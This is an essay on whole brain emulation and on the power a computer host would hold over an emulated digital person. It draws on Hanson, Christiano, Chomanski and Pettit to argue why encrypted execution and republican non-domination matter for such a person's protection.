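# Encrypted execution as a digital person's defence against its host

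## What is an emulated mind, and who is its host?

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software so faithfully that the software thinks and behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human, or even for a mouse. An emulated human would be the main case of a digital person, meaning a mind with a person's capacities that runs as software. A digital person's host is whoever controls the machine that runs this software. Unless something prevents it, the host can read, copy, pause, rewind, edit or delete the person, much as a computer's administrator can with any other program.

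Encrypted execution might protect a digital person from its host by running the person's program so that whoever operates the machine cannot read the program's state. Anders Sandberg, a pioneer of the ethics of emulation, suggested something similar in 2014, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since sketched a "secure home" in which a digital person could live behind encryption. Judging such proposals requires some understanding of what the program is and what a computer does when running it.

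### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg divides emulation into scanning a brain, building a model of its physiology, and running the model. In a passage that the philosopher Chomanski quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Sandberg asks for a model so faithful that its internal causal structure is "essentially the same as the original brain". The modeller need not copy every molecule, on the assumption that at some level of detail, the finer levels matter only through a few summary quantities. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) calls this assumption "scale separation". Nobody yet knows which level that is.

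The scan would probably destroy the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the version many people expect first, in which technicians freeze a brain and record it layer by layer. Laboratories already do something close to this with small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each nerve fibre from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes to produce a finished wiring diagram, called a connectome. Because wiring alone leaves much about how the brain works unknown, researchers also want recordings of its activity made while the animal was alive.

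Turning the diagram into a model takes some arithmetic and a good many guesses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the usual starting point. The connectome becomes a large table A, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses (contacts) from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. The table lacks the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell. The best-known model of a fruit fly's brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, fills these gaps in the bluntest possible way: every neuron gets the same properties, and one constant, found by trial and error, converts all the synapse counts into strengths. Each neuron then follows a simple rule. It accumulates charge from its inputs, leaks some of it away, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. Leaving out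 delays, the rule for one time step is roughly

$$v_i(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,v_i(t) + c\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

where v_i is the charge on neuron i, λ is the fraction that leaks away, c is the global constant, and s_j is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 if it has not. When v_i crosses the threshold, neuron i fires and its charge resets.

Running the model means repeating that calculation. The computer stores a state, which here is the list of all the charges. It applies a rule that turns the current state and the latest inputs into the next state, and it sends out some of the numbers as outputs. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a working example, in which the startup connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. Simulated dust on the antennae activates the model's touch neurons. The brain model updates, certain output neurons become active,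 and a separate controller turns their activity into a grooming movement. The movement changes what the body senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Eon's fly barely learns, so little changes in it besides this momentary activity. A human emulation would have to include changing synapses too, so its state would contain everything the person remembers and is currently thinking. A saved record of the complete state at one moment is called a snapshot. Anyone who has a snapshot and the rule can continue the person from that moment on any sufficiently powerful machine.

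A program could also imitate a person without emulating them. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches its target's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

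Behaviour can be a poor guide to whether a system faithfully emulates a brain. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), describes how Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, through a small network trained on real fly walking. The hybrid walked convincingly, although a fly's brain is about 500 times the size of the worm's and the combination makes no biological sense. A convincing digital human would raise the same doubt, with more at stake.

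### The assumption that someone is there

All talk of protecting a digital person from a host assumes that such a program could be a conscious person. If it could not, deleting one destroys a file. (Reading one might still wrong the human whose memories it contains, but that is a more ordinary sort of wrong.)

Chalmers thinks the assumption is probably right. He is closer to the functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so consciousness either vanishes when a single neuron is replaced, fades while the person sincerely insists that nothing is different, or stays. Chalmers finds the first two possibilities hard to believe. He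 admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

The main reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious is that the hardware may matter. Chomanski reports a 2022 argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that brains constantly translate information between electrical and chemical formats, and that consciousness may arise from this process as neurons specifically carry it out. If so, a model that reproduced every neuron's firing would miss what produces consciousness, and an emulation would have to copy the brain at some level below the neuron to have a chance of being conscious. Chomanski does not try to settle the matter, but he considers the chance of success high enough to deserve serious ethical thought, which is enough reason to consider the question of hosts.

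An emulated mind would have a host whether or not it is the same person as the original. Chalmers is unsure whether an upload of Dave would be Dave or a new person who remembers being him, but either way there would be a person on the machine.

### How far emulation has come

Emulation has so far produced complete wiring diagrams of very small animals and crude working models built on them. Researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* several times. The first whole-brain map of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons, appeared in 2024. A map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord followed in *Nature* in June 2026, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported, and that September *Cell* published a map of a male's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. Shiu's fly model got 91% of 164 testable predictions right, but Троицкий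 вариант — Наука points out that these concern only the start of feeding and the grooming of antennae. Eon's embodied fly still had no peer-reviewed paper by mid-October 2026, and the company says its model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, among other things. Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The largest finished maps of mammalian brain tissue cover about a cubic millimetre. The human one contains some 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully proofread 104. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal's brain at once, cell by cell. Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. For a human, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades", a guess by people who work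 on the problem and hope to solve it.

### Who the host is

Sandberg warns, in a passage Chomanski quotes, that an emulation's software and data are open to "anybody with access to the system on which they are running". The host is whoever controls the hardware on which a digital person runs, whether by right or by theft. Several parties may share that control or gain it later.

Suppose a clinic scans a dying woman and sends the file to a cloud company. The company runs her on computers it rents from an investment fund, and a chip maker on another continent designed the processors. A year later, an employee of the clinic sells a copy of the file.

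- The fund owns the hardware. It can cut the power or sell the machines, though it may never log in to one.
- The cloud company is the operator, and in daily life it is the host that matters most. Its administrators can inspect memory, take snapshots, and decide how much computing time she gets.
- The chip maker never comes near her. But its design settles what an operator can and cannot read, and if it has kept a secret way into its processors, that way leads into every machine that contains one.
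- The clinic made the scan and may still have it. It becomes a host as soon as it starts the file on a machine of its own. No protection that she acquires later, as a running person, will reach back to that file.
- The buyer of the stolen copy needed somebody else's access only once. From then on he has his own hardware and his own prisoner, who remembers the clinic and has no idea that another version of her is living elsewhere.

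One firm could fill most of these roles, and an early emulation project might well do its own scanning and run the emulation in its own building. The roles are still worth separating because a defence against one party may not work against another. For example, a contract binds the cloud company but does not stop a thief, and a chip that shuts out the operator still requires trust in the chip's maker.

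### Why encrypting the files is not enough

Encryption turns data into a form that is useless without a key. It can protect data stored on a disk and data in transit between machines, as when a browser connects to a bank. Both uses take little computing power and are widespread. A running mind would need encryption of data in use, which is much harder because it would have to protect the contents of a computer's memory and processor while the computer is working on them.

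A single neuron is enough to show why. Suppose it has a charge of 8, fires at a threshold of 10, and loses a quarter of its charge at each step. Two signals arrive, worth 3 each. The leak lowers the charge from 8 to 6, the signals raise it to 12, and the neuron fires.

A toy cipher could encrypt the stored charge of 8 by adding a secret key, 77. The disk then contains 85, and a thief who steals it learns nothing about the charge. But the computer cannot run the neuron correctly on 85. A quarter leaks away, leaving 63.75, the two signals bring it to 69.75, and subtracting the key gives −7.25 instead of the correct 12. Ordinary arithmetic also fails on the output of real ciphers, which scramble numbers far more thoroughly. So the computer first has to subtract 77 and put the plain 8 in its memory. An operator with access to that memory can read the 8 or replace it with a 2, which keeps the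 neuron from firing.

A mind would consist of billions of such numbers, and they would be exposed for as long as it was running. A loop with the timing of Eon's fly repeats 240,000 times an hour, and ordinary software keeps the state unencrypted in memory throughout. Encrypting the connection does not change this, because the receiving machine must decrypt the data before processing it. Giving the digital person her own key to the disk does not help either, because she cannot use it while she is stopped, and the machine must already have decrypted her before she can run.

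Encrypting stored data and data in transit is still useful. It would have made the data the clinic employee sold unreadable, provided he had no access to the key, and it stops an eavesdropper from getting a readable copy of a person as she is sent between two data centres. But it does not stop the operator. Shutting the operator out requires running the computation itself in a form the operator cannot read.

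Whether anyone can build encrypted execution for something as large as a mind is partly a technical question. How much the answer matters depends on whether law, ownership or competition between hosts could protect a digital person from her host just as well, and on the reasons for wanting encryption. People who defend encryption today mostly defend it as privacy against the state, which might otherwise read their letters and search their files. A digital person's host could do that and could also stop her in the middle of a thought, so the familiar case for privacy may not be the same as the case for protecting her.

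## What can a host do to a mind it can read and write?

A host with full access to a digital person has seven powers over her. It can read her, copy her, set her speed, rewind her, edit her, control what she senses, and delete her. None of this takes exotic equipment. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano writes the loop that runs a long-running program, whether Eon's fly or a person, with a rule C and a state S:

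$$(S_{t+1},\ \text{output}_t) = C(S_t,\ \text{input}_t)$$

Her input is whatever reaches her senses, and her output is whatever she says or does. Each of the seven powers lets a host act on one of these terms.

The formula also limits what she can notice. Her next thought depends only on her state, the input and the rule, so she cannot detect anything the host does that leaves all three unchanged.

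### The seven powers

The host reads her by looking at S, which changes no numbers, so she notices nothing. But it may not understand much of what it reads. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, points out that people could make an emulation while understanding very little about how a brain is organised, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. An early host might therefore have all her memories but be unable to find a particular one. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations ("ems"), suggests a partial shortcut: an em could read the surface of her mind by putting areas of its own brain into the same states as the matching areas of hers. The closest equivalents for a biological person are scanning her brain and reading her diary, which contains only what she chose to write down.

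Copying takes even less skill. The host duplicates S and runs the rule on both copies. Both remember being the original, and they start to differ as soon as they receive different inputs. Biology has no equivalent, since even identical twins do not share memories. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay from a think tank on emerging technology, gives money as the closest present-day comparison, because it is also stored on other people's computers and stolen by thieves. Unlike stolen money, which a bank can refund, a copy of a person cannot be recalled once it has been made.

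The host sets her speed by deciding how many times a second the computer applies the rule. At zero she is paused. A pause of a century would feel to her like no time at all, because the last thought before it and the first thought after it are consecutive. General anaesthesia comes close, though the patient's body keeps ageing. Running faster has no biological equivalent. Suppose, for illustration, that a host runs her at a thousand times human speed. One day for the host is then 1,000 days for her, or about 2.7 years. If an administrator left her in an empty virtual room for a two-day weekend, she would spend about five and a half years there. She could discover the difference only from an outside clock, and the host decides what she sees of the outside. Hanson expects the cost of hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed, so running those 2.7 years in a day would cost the host about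 as much as running them at the ordinary pace.

Rewinding means overwriting S with an old snapshot. She loses everything she has learned, decided or come to resent since then, and carries on from the middle of an earlier thought. She can notice only if the outside world has moved on and the host lets her see it. Hanson thinks ems could save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, which would give a host at least 288 snapshots to choose from for each day she lives. Certain sedatives offer a weak comparison, since a patient can talk under them and remember nothing later. But a doctor has to give the drug beforehand, and it doesn't remove physical evidence such as a bruise, whereas a host can decide afterwards to erase an event and leave no trace of it in her.

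The host can edit her by changing numbers in S or by changing the rule itself. Crude edits are easy. In Shiu's fly model, changing one constant alters the strength of every synapse. Removing the memory of a single conversation, or making her fond of her employer, would take a detailed understanding that isn't needed to build an emulation, and Hanson assumes that his ems' brains allow only a limited set of useful tweaks. She might notice a clumsy edit if it left her memories at odds with her habits, but a host that saw her notice could restore the snapshot and try a different edit. Surgeons, drugs and indoctrination can also change a biological person's mind, but a surgeon cannot restore the brain to its earlier state and try again.

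The host also supplies her input and receives her output, so it controls what she senses and whom she can contact. It can put her in a garden, a cell or total darkness, and it can pose as her sister when it answers her letters. A prisoner in solitary confinement is in a similar position, except that his jailers do not control when his body gets hungry or tired. Her chance of detecting a false world depends on how well the host makes it. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. An em in an unusual situation would therefore suspect a test and behave especially loyally.

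The host can delete her without understanding S, simply by erasing every record of it. She notices nothing, because she has no next state in which to notice it. This is much like killing somebody in their sleep. Hanson's ems would mostly not see the end of a short-lived copy that way, since other copies of the same person go on and regard it as a part of themselves they chose not to remember. That attitude makes more sense for somebody who agreed to the arrangement than for somebody whose host erases the last copy. The opposite danger is being unable to die. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but a person can exercise it only if nobody has kept a snapshot.

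### Why rewinding changes interrogation

A host can rewind a digital person after questioning her, which erases her memory of the session but not what the host learned. In an ordinary interrogation, the prisoner can infer from the questions what her questioner already knows, and a trick that fails once will probably fail again because she remembers it. Christiano describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of him and exposes it to a billion different inputs, looking for one that makes him respond as the attacker wants. He would face each input with no memory of the others.

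The arithmetic is unkind to her. Let p be the share of possible conversations that would bring out her secret, and let the questioner try n of them at random, restoring the snapshot each time. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose she is careful enough that only one conversation in a thousand would work. The questioner then has about a 10% chance of success after 100 restarts, about 63% after 1,000, and about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000) after 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often this would work on anyone. Greater caution only increases the number of restarts he needs, and does so proportionally. If she becomes a thousand times more careful, so that only one conversation in a million would work, he needs five million restarts to reach the same 99.3%.

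He has to change something each time, because if the program contains no randomness, the same snapshot given the same words will always produce the same answer. So p describes the range of things he might say to her, not variation in her mood.

A questioner can also do better than random guessing. Christiano notes that an attacker only has to find one situation in which the target lets their guard down, and can then "escalate from there". Suppose that getting the secret takes three concessions: she agrees to talk, she accepts that the stranger is a friend of her brother, and she believes that her brother urgently needs her password. If each has one chance in a thousand, only one conversation in a billion gets through all three. But if the questioner saves a new snapshot after each concession and restarts from there, he needs about 1,000 attempts for each stage, or 3,000 altogether.

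The host also keeps what a digital person reveals before he restores her to an earlier state. If she mentions her brother's nickname in one session, he can use it to introduce himself in the next. Christiano lists this as a separate danger, because a person who has been restored to an earlier state may have revealed things that they no longer remember revealing.

The host can shorten the search by speeding up the mind and copying it. Five thousand hour-long conversations, held one after another, would take about seven months at normal speed and five hours at a thousand times that speed. With 5,000 copies running in parallel at the faster speed, they would take under four seconds. No human could converse that fast, so the questioner would have to be software, perhaps another emulation.

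Rewinding a person and questioning her again does not always extract a secret. It fails if she would not reveal the secret in any conversation, although few people could be sure that this was true of them. Rewinding is most dangerous to secrets that the questioner can check, such as a password, which he can try. If he wants the names of her accomplices, 5,000 rounds of pressure will produce plenty of invented names along with the real ones, and he may be unable to tell them apart.

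Reading a mind also has honest uses. Hanson suggests that courts could consult archived copies of an emulated mind to establish what it knew or intended at a given moment, which might clear a defendant whom no other evidence could help.

### Torture, forced labour and engineered consent

A biological torturer has to work within limits that his victim's body sets. People faint, go into shock and die. A digital person does none of these things unless the host's software makes her, and a host that controls her senses and speed could put years of pain into an afternoon. Hanson observed in 1994 that somebody could torture an upload "without leaving any direct physical evidence". If the host then restores a snapshot from that morning, the victim cannot testify either. (She still went through it, of course. What she has lost is the memory.)

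The standard illustration of forced labour is "Lena", a short story that qntm published in 2021 and that Christiano recommends to his readers. It takes the form of an encyclopaedia article about the first scan of a human brain that runs properly on a computer. The scan, of a young man named Miguel Acevedo, spreads, and people all over the world put it to work, always starting it from the same moment in his life. Acevedo wakes up cheerful and cooperative because he thinks he has just taken part in a historic experiment. His operators have found through trial and error that he works best if they tell him the year is 2033. The original Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but by then he has no say.

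The operators in the story mainly copy Acevedo, rewind him and control what he learns about the world, which scarcely requires understanding his brain. This is probably the story's most useful lesson, because it suggests that the worst uses of a mind could come well before anyone can decode a memory. The story is no better evidence than other fiction of what people would actually do. qntm has since written that it is not really about uploading, and a reader in the MetaFilter discussion *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) made a similar point, calling the uploading "far-fetched" but not the inhumanity.

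The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks something like it would really happen, and his mechanism also depends on copying. An owner makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and records what they achieve. Every other copy must then match that level or suffer terrible pain. In an exchange with Hanson on the economics site Econlib, Caplan argues that such threats would work better than they did for past slave owners, who could not tell laziness from inability. A slave owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. An owner who knows exactly what a worker can do can set a quota she is able to meet, so he will rarely have to carry out the threat.

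The test would measure what a terrified person can manage in one burst, which is a poor guide to what she can keep up for years. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, added that the owner's information is good only if the work stays much the same, and that a human who checks on fast emulations once a day would see them once every three or four of their years. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, whom nobody at home could supervise.

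An owner might prefer a worker who agrees. Suppose the cloud company wants the woman it is running to sign a contract that lets it sell copies of her. It makes 5,000 copies and gives each a different sales pitch. If one pitch in a thousand would persuade her, about five copies sign and the rest refuse. The company deletes every copy except one that signed. It now has a willing worker and a truthful transcript of a polite conversation, and an inspector would find no edit to her brain. A signature normally matters because the person could have refused and the refusal would have stood, but here the company discarded almost 5,000 refusals.

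A host can select for docility before any emulation exists. Caplan expects owners to choose docile people to scan, and one of his readers, Matt Cederholm, asked why they would not look for people who enjoy servitude. No encryption would prevent this, because the host would get the docility it wanted by choosing whom to scan.

### Why emulations would fear theft

A thief who steals one copy of a digital person has all the same powers over that copy as whoever ordinarily runs the machine. *The Age of Em* predicts, according to the summary of its security chapter, that most ems (brain emulations) would "fear mind-theft as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments".

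As well as torture, slavery and exposed secrets, the theft of a mind can lead to lost investments in its training. In Hanson's 1994 article, training an upload resembles writing software because the first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap. A family of copies might spend years training one member as an excellent contract lawyer, then recover the expense by charging more for each copy's work than that copy costs to run. A thief who steals the trained lawyer can undercut the family because the thief has paid for none of the training.

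The damage also has no natural limit. Hanson warned that pirates who obtained one copy of an upload could make millions more, hide them and force them to work under torture. He expected this threat to make uploads somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and they might hesitate to travel as data without strong cryptography. IEET's essay suggests similar protections for an uploaded copy: encryption, a location-finder and a way to erase itself if stolen. The self-destructing skull is more convincing, because an erase function that exists only in software does nothing until somebody runs the software, and a thief can make a spare copy first.

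Hanson expects that some emulations would not fear theft and would let anybody copy and run them. His forecasts are reasoned guesses about one possible future, made by applying standard economics and other sciences to a world where he assumes emulations are cheap and regulation is light. But the fear of theft requires only that anyone with the file can run a mind, and that some people would want to.

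### Which hosts would want to do it?

Four motives are worth separating, because a defence that works against one of them may do nothing about another.

Profit is the most discussed motive, and people disagree about how strong it would be. Hanson accepts that owners could enslave ems but thinks that low wages would "remove most profits from slave ownership". Once enough different ems compete for work, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities an em needs. An owner has to pay for the hardware whether or not the worker is free, so he gains only the rest of the wage from slavery.

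But with a factor of four, his profit could still be large. He gains almost nothing if the wage is only just above the cost of running her, but he keeps three-quarters of what she earns if it is four times the cost. Hanson's argument also wouldn't apply at first. He expects wages to fall this far by the time people have scanned about 1,000 humans to make competing workers and found about 1,000 useful ways of tweaking them. Before then, emulated workers would be scarce and expensive, so stealing one would be most profitable when the law had the least experience of them.

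On Econlib, Hanson and Caplan also argue over whether terror gets good work out of people. Hanson says that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour, and that nobody gets the best out of the world's few hundred most productive people by hurting them. Caplan replies that this research concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they did difficult and creative work quickly in fear of their lives. One example is not much to go on, as Caplan half concedes, but it does show that fear and complex work can go together. (Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they are not, he considers his own scenario wonderful news for humans.)

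A host who wants money will stop enslaving a person when it is no longer profitable. Protection against such a host does not have to be perfect, as long as it makes enslaving her more expensive than hiring her. A worker is a bad investment if the host cannot rewind her, edit her or frighten her into working.

Curiosity takes less effort to satisfy. An administrator might look through a famous client's memories for the same reason that hospital staff sometimes open a celebrity's medical records. A scientist has a better reason and a greater temptation, because a snapshot lets her put the same person in the same state through two versions of an experiment that differ in one detail, which no psychologist has ever been able to do. Curious hosts are probably the easiest to stop. Most snoops will give up if access is blocked and every attempt is logged, and a scientist who hopes to publish has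 to explain how she got her results.

A blackmailing host might run a copy of a man's wife and send the man recordings of her begging for help. The blackmailer has to contact the husband, which gives the police a trail to follow, and the husband can refuse to pay. Encrypting the wife's state would only partly help, because the blackmailer could still threaten to delete her without being able to read it. He might not even need a copy of her, since a program that imitated her well enough would make an equally frightening recording, and the husband would have no good way to check.

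Cruelty is the hardest motive to defend against from outside. A sadist does not need his victim to produce anything, so he does not care that wages are low or that frightened people work badly. He also need not contact anybody or sell stolen goods. He may not care whom he hurts, so if one mind is well protected, he can look for another that is not. Encryption might therefore save the person who has it without reducing the number of victims. It could still matter more to that person here than against any other motive, because no buyer, employer or relative may ever learn that she exists, and whatever protects her has to work inside the sadist's own machine.

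Most hosts would probably have none of these motives most of the time. A company that rents out computers mainly wants its customers to pay. It would still have all seven powers over each customer, and so would anyone who later bought the company.

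## What is wrong with such power if the host never uses it?

Suppose the cloud company runs the woman for forty years and never reads a memory, makes a copy or restores a snapshot without asking her. It may not have wronged her, because its power was dangerous only for what the company might have done, and it did none of those things. Or she may have been unfree for all forty years, because she depended on the company's goodwill. If only the danger matters, a well-behaved host is protection enough, but if the power is itself an injury, she needs a host that cannot misbehave.

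### What makes a digital person vulnerable

In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) imagines people stuck in a pit where mudslides do the most harm to those at the bottom. At first they are vulnerable only to the mud. Then someone higher up gets a rope that would be easy to throw. Whether the person below gets buried now depends on what the rope's owner decides, which Vrousalis calls relational vulnerability. A digital person is vulnerable in both ways, because an earthquake could destroy her hardware and her safety also depends on what her host decides.

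According to Vrousalis, one person, B, is relationally vulnerable to another, A, if three conditions hold together:

- B lacks something that she needs in order to flourish.
- She can get it only from A.
- A is free to withhold it.

He offers these conditions as sufficient for vulnerability, so there may be other ways of being vulnerable. Chomanski uses them to define extreme vulnerability, then loosens each one so that vulnerability comes in degrees. B is less vulnerable if several independent providers could supply what she needs, if it matters less to her, or if there are more conditions on A's freedom to refuse.

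A digital person needs computing time from her host, and little could matter more to her, since she cannot think without it. Extra speed matters less. If she already runs at a human pace, running twice as fast would only be a convenience. She is less vulnerable if ten companies would run her than if only one would, provided that her current host lets her leave and the ten are independent. If they all rent their machines from the same fund, the fund could stop all ten. The host's freedom to withhold computing time could range from being able to switch her off on a whim to having to give ninety days' notice and persuade a court.

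The definition fits some of the seven powers badly, because a host that reads or copies her withholds nothing. One could stretch it by saying that she needs to be left alone, and that only those with access to her can leave her alone. But extra hosts, which protect her from being switched off, make this need harder to meet. Suppose five companies each have her complete state, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing her. If failing means refusing to run her, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If it means selling a copy of her, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

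Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, writes that an emulation has no self-contained body, may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive, and is open to "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski compares this condition to that of a very small child, except that an emulated person would have an adult's mind and might never grow out of it.

### The genie's offer

To find out when such vulnerability is wrong, Chomanski imagines an indestructible device hidden in a person's body. Whoever controls it can change her moods, her intelligence or her whole personality from a distance, or kill her by pressing a button. If a man called Balthasar accepts a genie's offer, a frozen embryo that would otherwise almost certainly never develop will grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will have the device inside her, and Balthasar alone will control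 it.

Chomanski first sets the offer in a world where everyone always does what justice requires. There, he thinks, the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it, because the child, though completely in Balthasar's power, is completely safe. He then moves the offer to a world of selfish people who often want nothing more than to make others suffer. It is now wrong to make the offer or accept it, and supervisors would not help, because they would be just as cruel as Balthasar.

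The real world contains some people of each kind and a majority who mostly look after themselves, so it is much less clear whether Balthasar may accept. Even if he isn't cruel, he might neglect the child whenever her interests conflicted with his own, or not know how to help her. Chomanski concludes that the answer depends largely on what others can be expected to do with their power. He thinks the same is true of scientists who create emulations, so he looks for institutions that would reward treating emulations well, such as protection agencies that compete for emulations as customers.

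The genie cases support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. They test whether Balthasar may accept the offer, and an offer can be worth accepting even if part of it is bad. In the just world the child gets a decent life instead of none, which is a good reason to accept the offer, whatever one thinks of the device. Chomanski grants that prolonging this kind of vulnerability indefinitely would be bad for an adult, other things being equal.

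Suppose the child is now thirty, has found out about the device, and asks Balthasar for the controls. He refuses, and truthfully tells her that he will never use them. If a power were objectionable only for its expected use, she would have no complaint, because the chance of abuse in his world is zero. I suspect most people would side with her anyway. Someone who agrees with Chomanski could answer that nobody can really imagine a risk of zero, so people may side with her only because they still sense a danger that the story rules out. That is a fair worry about any case so far from ordinary life.

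Real hosts come with no such guarantee, and a digital person may need a host for a very long time. Suppose she has a 1% chance each year of coming under the control of an abusive host, whether through a sale, a theft or a new manager. The chance that this happens at least once is about 33% over forty years and 95% over three hundred, and an emulation that does not age might well live that long. The 1% is invented, but any yearly risk that never falls will add up in the same way. So even if only abuse matters, having a kind host today is not much protection.

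### A kind master is still a master

Republicans judge the good host more harshly. (These are followers of a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome, not members of the American party.) Roman republicans thought that a slave was unfree under any master (*dominus*), even a kind one. Their modern successors call the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not anyone uses it.

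In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the political theorist Frank Lovett describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and please him, so the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would become freer as he got better at pleasing his master, which seems strange.

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) uses a metaphor from Isaiah Berlin, who thought that a choice is free only if every door is open, including the doors a person does not want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close a door at will, because otherwise anyone who walks through does so with the doorkeeper's permission. An administrator with full access to a digital person is such a doorkeeper for all her choices, including choices about what to think.

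Berlin held that a person's freedom depends even on options she does not want, because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit calls this objection "devastating" to any theory that equates freedom with getting what one wants. It matters even more for a digital person, because a host with enough skill could edit her preferences, whereas the prisoner has to change his own. Her saying that she is happy would then be poor evidence that she is free.

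Critics reply that non-domination is just another name for security against interference, so a person who will never be interfered with is missing nothing. Lovett answers that she might have this security only because her master is exceptionally kind, and she would still have a master. The republican remedy is to make him "less of a master" by limiting his power or her dependence on him, rather than to make him a better person. This answer will probably not persuade anyone unmoved by the example of the slave, since it relies on the same intuition.

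Vrousalis takes a position in between. He denies that mere power over someone is enough for domination, "as any parent or lover knows". The powerful person must also take advantage of that power in a disrespectful way, but he can do so without exercising it. A playground bully takes advantage of his ability to beat up other children when they do what he wants without being hit. In the same way, a host that has never deleted anyone might have residents who never complain about the rent because it could delete them.

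Pettit's practical test for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The woman in the cloud has good reason for both, because the company has so far chosen not to misuse its power over her but could choose differently.

Republicans accept that a host may have power, provided that its use of that power is controlled. On one account, effective rules that everybody concerned knows about are enough, while on another, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second account with an example of Pettit's, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he is following her instructions. A digital person could likewise let her host pause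 her, or restore yesterday's snapshot, on terms that she has set and can change. The host would then have power over her without being her master, provided that something stops it from ignoring the terms.

### What would a defence have to change?

Imagine two companies that want to run her. One chooses its staff carefully, pays them well and audits their work, but its administrators could open her state at any time. She puts the chance of abuse at one in a million per year. The other has ordinary staff, but its machines keep her state unreadable to them, except through an obscure flaw that a determined attacker might find. She puts the chance of abuse there at one in ten thousand per year.

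If only the likelihood of abuse matters, the digital person should choose the company with the careful staff, but a republican has a reason to prefer the machines locked by encryption. For Pettit, domination depends partly on how easily and safely someone could interfere, and at the careful company any administrator could do so in a few keystrokes. Because domination comes in degrees, the encryption does not have to be perfect to make her freer.

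But she couldn't base an estimate of one in a million on her own experience, which would be the same with a good host as with a bad one that rewound her whenever she noticed something. Outside engineers can at least examine a lock before she moves in. Because abuse is so hard to detect, even someone who thinks only abuse matters has a reason to want the power removed.

A host's moral obligations are a weaker safeguard. In a 2015 passage that Chomanski quotes, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza conclude that someone who manages a simulated world, and can adjust its inhabitants' psychology, send disasters, resurrect the dead and return to a save point, would have "the obligations of a god". An ordinary landlord can say that his tenant's unhappiness is not his business, but a host that controls a digital person's surroundings, company and nerves can hardly say the same.

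An obligation that nobody enforces, however, leaves all seven powers with the host. It makes abuse less likely only if hosts care about their obligations. The people in Chomanski's just world already do, and the people in his cruel one would ignore them. For a republican, a god who fulfils every obligation is still a kindly master, because the people in his world have no way to hold him to them. Enforcement would help with both abuse and the host's unchecked power, but Chomanski points out that the enforcers would be ordinary people with their own interests, and republicans also worry about the state's unchecked power.

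### Dependence that people accept

People are often at others' mercy. A patient under anaesthetic cannot object to anything the surgeon does, an airline passenger trusts her life to strangers behind a locked cockpit door, and a small child would die without adults. Few people think any of them is a victim, so it is not obvious why a digital person would be one.

Chomanski answers that adults usually choose to depend on others, and that they do so less heavily and for less time than an emulation depends on her host. People rarely need their friends in order to survive, and a flight ends within hours. A newly created emulation has not chosen her dependence, needs her host for everything, and may need it for as long as she exists. Children do not choose their parents either, but they outgrow their dependence. Chomanski could have added that a pilot has every reason to land safely because he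 is on the plane too, whereas a host loses only a customer if a digital person dies.

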